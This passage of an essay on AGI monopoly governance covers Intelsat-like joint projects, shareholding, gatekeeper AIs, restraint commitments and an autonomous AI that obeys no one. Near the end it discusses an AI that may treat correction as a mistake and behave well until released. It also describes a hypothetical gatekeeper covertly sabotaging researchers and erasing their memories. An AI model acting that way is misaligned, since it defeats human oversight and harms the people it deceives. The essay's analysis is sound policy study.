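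Forethought also proposes physical checks, because the United States could seize the data centers once it had an AGI. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. These checks protect a stored model better than a running one, because someone has to decrypt the weights to use the AGI. Unless special hardware keeps the weights secret while the chips run, whoever controls the data center can copy them.

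The kill switches bring back the unilateralist's curse. If any one of nine leaders could shut the project down, and each had an independent 5 percent chance per year of doing so by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown in a year would be 37 percent. Requiring several leaders to agree would prevent most of these mistakes, but the United States would then need to win over only a few allies to keep the machines running.

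Insiders are a danger too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project prepare plans in case insiders try to seize power, and keep the staff who measure risks separate from those who manage them.

Cheap training defeats the plan's central aim, which is a monopoly on AGI. Members promise to seek approval only for training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, which is twice the estimate for Grok 4 and about 80,000 times the size of the run Byrnes expects. The project could lower the limit, but its main penalty is to cut a country off from trade in AI, which would do little to deter someone who trains an AGI at home. The project would need a police force, and the plan has no rules for one.

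### When a member leaves

Any member could leave Intelsat on three months' notice, according to *Article XVI*, a copy of the withdrawal rules on the website of Japan's space agency, JAXA. A departing member lost its votes as soon as it gave notice but still owed its share of earlier commitments. The other members could vote to treat a country that broke the agreement as having left. United Nations treaty records show that the Republic of China (Taiwan) gave notice on September 10, 1976, and that its membership ended on December 10.

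Forethought's draft treaty has no exit clause. Copying Intelsat's exit clause would not be enough, because a country that left Intelsat lost access to the satellites, while a country that left an AGI project would keep its engineers, what they had learned and any data centers on its soil. If the United States left, it would take half the project's chips. The other members would be free of the American majority but would lose their only influence over the strongest member.

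A small member such as New Zealand, by contrast, cannot credibly threaten to leave, because it would lose its profits and its votes and gain almost nothing. An exit clause could require departing members to keep obeying the training limit, but the remaining members would have to enforce it, and they could hardly do so against the United States.

### Selling shares to rivals

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model that relies on property law instead of a new international body. One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them, impose special taxes or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks rivals who own part of the winner have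 less reason to race against it or sabotage it. He also compares the model with a nationalized American project, which would leave out the 95.8 percent of people who live outside the United States.

However, an owner's share of the votes can differ from their share of the company. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and suggests reserving the strongest for founders and other key parties. A founder who held one of these in every 1,000 shares could outvote all the other shareholders combined if their shares carried one vote each. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that ideally both profits and votes would be widely spread.

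A foreign government could easily sell its shares in protest, but it would lose its votes without weakening the company, and it would regain its reason to build a rival. Bostrom concedes that China might build a rival even while it owned shares, because US export restrictions could stop it from buying the company's best AI.

The host government is best placed to break the arrangement. Bostrom notes that it can already order defense contractors to put its needs first, and that AGI companies may be even more tempting targets because they could earn enormous profits while employing few people. He proposes giving powerful people at home and abroad a financial stake in the company's independence and spreading its data centers across several countries, which could seize them if the US government broke its word. But owners who would lose money if the government seized the company can only object,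 and their objections may not matter to a government whose AGI has made it the strongest in the world.

Bostrom's model is meant for the period before full superintelligence, and he hopes that wiser arrangements will be possible afterward. It restrains the company more than the enforcer, because the host government would do any policing needed to protect the company's lead. Cheap training would also lower the value of the shares. If tens of thousands of people can train their own AGI, competition will reduce the profits that were supposed to make rivals content to stay out of the race.

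### An AI with one job

The makers of a powerful AI could give it only one task instead of dividing control of it. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a "gatekeeper", a superintelligence whose goal is to prevent anyone from creating another one while interfering as little as possible. It might begin by spreading ideas that discourage such research. It could then distract researchers who persisted and, as a last resort, sabotage their work, perhaps by secretly making them forget their progress. People would otherwise govern themselves, but they would never get any technology that only another superintelligence could invent.

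In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" that would be smarter than people, but not enormously so, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would have strong inhibitions against rapidly increasing its own intelligence and against doing things that most people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand. But it would also help abolish disease and scarcity, so its mandate is much wider than the gatekeeper's.

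Tegmark's example shows that a narrow goal can permit very intrusive methods, since erasing a researcher's memories might well be the least disruptive way to stop them. The gatekeeper also needs a precise definition of what to prevent. Waiting until someone is running a rival superintelligence may be too late, but stopping training runs requires watching every machine that could perform one. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to go from unimpressive to superintelligent in at most two years, so a cautious gatekeeper would have to stop research that still looked harmless.

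Testing each AI and allowing the safe ones would not help much. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes points out that an AI that keeps learning might fail a test of some skill and then learn that skill later.

Watching everyone would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 million computers are powerful enough to train an AGI and 100 of them are doing so. A detector that catches 99 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest would raise about 100,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct, and investigating the others would mean looking closely at innocent people's work.

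The gatekeeper could limit the damage by reporting only forbidden training and discarding everything else it saw, so no official could read anyone's messages. That would protect privacy better than human inspectors would. But anyone who could change the definition of "forbidden" could make the same system look for dissidents. The makers could prevent this by locking the definition permanently, but then nobody could correct a mistake in it.

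Cheap training is less of a problem for this design than for a joint project, because a superintelligence could watch far more machines than any police force. But the cheaper training becomes, the more of people's lives the gatekeeper has to monitor.

### A monopoly that ends

A monopoly could also be temporary. The holder would stop others from building general AI for a few years, spread defenses such as secure software and clean indoor air, and then give up its power. Goertzel's proposed AI Nanny would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Forethought favors at least a short-term monopoly, and thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time during rapid progress could be hugely valuable.

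Whether the monopoly should end depends on how well defenders can stop attacks by then. In the running example, 10,000 builders together launch one dangerous AGI every ten years on average. Suppose a monopoly stops them from building for the first ten of 30 years and then ends. If defenders can by then stop 99 percent of attacks, the chance of disaster in the remaining 20 years is 2 percent. If they can stop only half, the chance is 63 percent.

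The delay can also make the end of the monopoly more dangerous. If training costs kept falling threefold a year, a run that cost $1 billion at the start would cost about $17,000 ten years later. The holder could slow this by banning research, but when the ban ended, people would resume the research with better chips. The defenses may therefore not be ready by an end date set in advance, but if the monopoly lasts until they are ready, the holder decides when that is.

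Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because the United States gave up control of it on schedule. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 percent of the votes under an interim agreement that required new negotiations later. The definitive agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped its share at 40 percent, however much it used the system. Forethought's AGI plan also calls for an interim agreement, to be replaced by a definitive one within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner.

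The United States had agreed to give up influence later in exchange for a quick deal and control over the early choices, such as which type of satellite to use. Everyone involved expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the United States would probably have lost that influence anyway. It also needed other countries to build ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. An AGI holder's lead, however, might grow. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to trade later influence for an early agreement, and leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments on a member with a decisive advantage.

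In emergencies, the Roman Republic appointed dictators for at most six months, and for about three centuries they gave up the office. Their soldiers were citizens who expected to go home, and other officials still held power in Rome. Julius Caesar, whose legions were loyal to him personally, became dictator for life in 44 BC. An AGI holder with an obedient AI would be more like Caesar than like the earlier dictators, because the holder's forces would have no homes to return to.

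Depending on its character, a holder of dominant power might still step down because it wanted to be rid of the burden, feared what a successor would do with the power, or believed in the promise it had made.

### Making promises credible

A dominant state could instead try to convince others that it will not abuse its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could do this. They worry mainly about preventive war, because a rival that expects to be at America's mercy might attack first. They use "trampling" to mean exploiting a decisive lead in AI to threaten another country's survival. They are not sure such a lead will be possible, but think that fear of one could be enough to start a war.

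Patell and Guest identify two reasons to doubt that a country would keep a promise of restraint. The first is the power shift, in which a penalty that frightens the country today may become trivial once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. The second is the type shift, in which new leaders take over, or the same leaders want different things when domination becomes easy.

A numerical example adapted from the paper's model shows why a government can't prove its restraint by making a sacrifice. Suppose that dominating the world is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and that either would lose 20 in a preventive war. If a government can appear restrained by giving up 15 now, both kinds will do it, so the rival learns nothing from it. If it must give up 30, the restrained government would rather face the war, but the aggressive one will still make the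 sacrifice because it expects to come out 70 ahead.

A penalty that falls only on governments that break the promise works better. If the penalty is 120, even the aggressive government keeps the promise, because it would lose 20 overall by breaking it. The rival can then rely on the promise without knowing which kind of government it faces. But it is hard to find a penalty larger than the prize. Voters may not punish a leader for deceiving a foreign enemy, especially if their own country gains, and a state that dominates the world can do without other countries' trust.

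Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make an abuse harder. Congress could demand more say over the use of force, but the wording would matter. A 2014 bill that failed to pass covered operations lasting more than a week by members of the armed forces, and an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

### Removing the option

Some measures would go further and make trampling impossible. Patell and Guest call these "foreclosure guarantees". The United States could, for example, build only AIs that can't design devastating weapons, or that refuse to even when the president orders it. Developers can't yet make AIs refuse reliably, and anyone who has an AI's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. An AI that refuses might also help to build a successor that doesn't. If every generation had to pass the refusal on to the next, developers could no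 longer correct their own mistakes.

Rivals would also need proof that the United States had no secret AI without the guarantee. Inspectors might be able to provide that proof if training required enormous data centers, but not if ten chips are enough, because the US government could hide ten chips. An enforcer seems necessary because nobody can find all the builders, but that also prevents the enforcer from proving that it has kept its word.

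A more modest measure is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specification, the document that sets out how a developer's AI should behave. Patell and Guest see this mainly as a signal, since officials could remove the clause. They suggest auditing any removal and limiting access to versions without it.

The clause on respecting sovereignty creates a conflict for an enforcer, whose job includes overriding a foreign government that shelters dangerous builders. An AI that always respected sovereignty would refuse to do this, so the enforcer would fail in the case that distinguishes it from a treaty. The specification could allow an exception for preventing catastrophe, but an aggressive holder would then only have to convince the AI, or itself, that a catastrophe was near.

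### Escrow, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest describe three more speculative mechanisms, and say that the United States seems very unlikely to accept any of them today.

In an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand something valuable to a third party and lose it if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest favor AI chips, which America could keep in another country and use remotely as long as it kept its promise. The amount is hard to set because growth could make the deposit trivial. A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3 percent of America's yearly output, but it would be 0.03 percent if AI multiplied that output by 100. They mention historical artifacts as an asset that AI wouldn't make more plentiful. A powerful enough state could also take its deposit back by force, though the third party might destroy it first.

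In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such shields would have to make up most of the arsenal, and rivals would have to be sure that nobody could tamper with them. Each weapon would also have to detect whether an attack had really happened, and both sides would have reasons to deceive it. A missile that disables itself on entering a particular country's airspace only has to determine its location, which is much easier.

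Automatic degradation would punish the holder without waiting for anyone to decide. For example, a switch could cut electricity to military data centers if sensors detected that the United States had struck first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But a false alarm that shut down data centers could disable a country's defenses during a war, and an enemy might try to cause a false alarm.

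All three mechanisms weaken when training is cheap. A holder that has put its chips in escrow can train a new AI on ten others, and one with only defensive weapons can have that AI design other kinds. Patell and Guest suggest that attempts to build unrestricted systems could also trigger the penalties, but someone would have to detect a training run on ten chips.

Their case for restraint is stronger when rivals are uncertain. A rival that isn't sure the United States will win, or that it would want to trample anyone if it did, may need only a little reassurance to decide against war. The promise of restraint may also need to last only until the rival catches up. This is a good argument for using these measures to avoid a war on the way to AGI, but it does less to justify a monopoly. A monopoly exists to stop anyone from catching up, so people living under one would need the promise to hold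 for as long as it lasted. The measures also protect foreign states more than the monopoly holder's own citizens.

### An AI that obeys nobody

If no person can be trusted with the power, it could go to an AI that takes orders from no one. Byrnes thinks there are only two plausible ways to use AI against the danger of catastrophe, a pivotal act or very powerful AIs with good motivations that do what they think best instead of simply following instructions. He doesn't defend this claim in detail. He also imagines an AI that arranges a long period of reflection for humanity, defers to the result and shuts itself down when appropriate.

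This would remove several dangers. Plotters couldn't capture the monopoly by taking over the government or company that ran it, because the AI wouldn't obey them. The AI would have no successor to corrupt the system, and no general could order it to fire on a crowd. Cheap training would be less of a problem for the AI than for any human institution, as long as it stayed in power. If it deleted itself, the danger would return as soon as someone trained another AGI.

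But the outcome would then depend on whether the autonomous AI's motives were good. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a human-run monopoly has a 20 percent chance of becoming a tyranny and a 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI. If these risks are independent, it has a 72 percent chance of avoiding both. The autonomous AI is then the better choice if the chance that its makers get its motives wrong is below 28 percent, nearly three times the monopoly's chance of losing control of its obedient AI.

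Good motives are probably much harder to produce than obedience. People can tell an obedient AI to stop if it misunderstands an order, but an AI that acts on its own judgment may regard the correction as a mistake. Its makers would also have to know that its motives were good before they released it, and an AI with bad motives would have a strong reason to behave well until then. Byrnes himself expects that, without a conceptual breakthrough, brain-like AGI will be deceptive and indifferent to whether people live. On his view, the chance of failure is currently far above 28 percent.

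The makers would also have to decide what counts as good. They could leave that question to the AI, have it follow some process of public reflection, or write in their own values. In each case a small group would make the choice for everyone, so the problem of human power would remain, concentrated in the period before the AI was switched on.

### Setting limits in time

Other countries can't force an enforcer with a decisive strategic advantage to obey a limit. A limit can therefore bind such a country only if it is built into the way the country exercises power, as with a divided key, a weapon that can't fire first or an AI that refuses certain orders. Someone has to put these limits in place while the future enforcer can still be made to accept them.

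The future holder of dominant power will accept limits only while it needs something from other countries. Forethought lists what America's allies could use as leverage: chip-making machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, talented researchers, and access to their markets. It expects governments to bargain much harder if they believe that AGI is close, but notes that America's dependence on its allies could end once it has enough chips to develop AGI. Governments that don't know who will win have another reason to agree to limits, because each might want them on a foreign winner, but a government that is confident of winning has much less reason to agree.

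Cheap training would take away most of this leverage, because a builder who needs ten chips doesn't need ASML's next machine or an ally's money. In Byrnes's scenario, the winner might be a small research group unknown to governments, so they wouldn't know whom to bargain with until the group had its AGI. Governments could pass laws in advance requiring every laboratory to divide the keys to any powerful new system or share control of it. But these laws would depend on the group reporting its discovery when it had the least reason to fear the consequences of keeping it secret.
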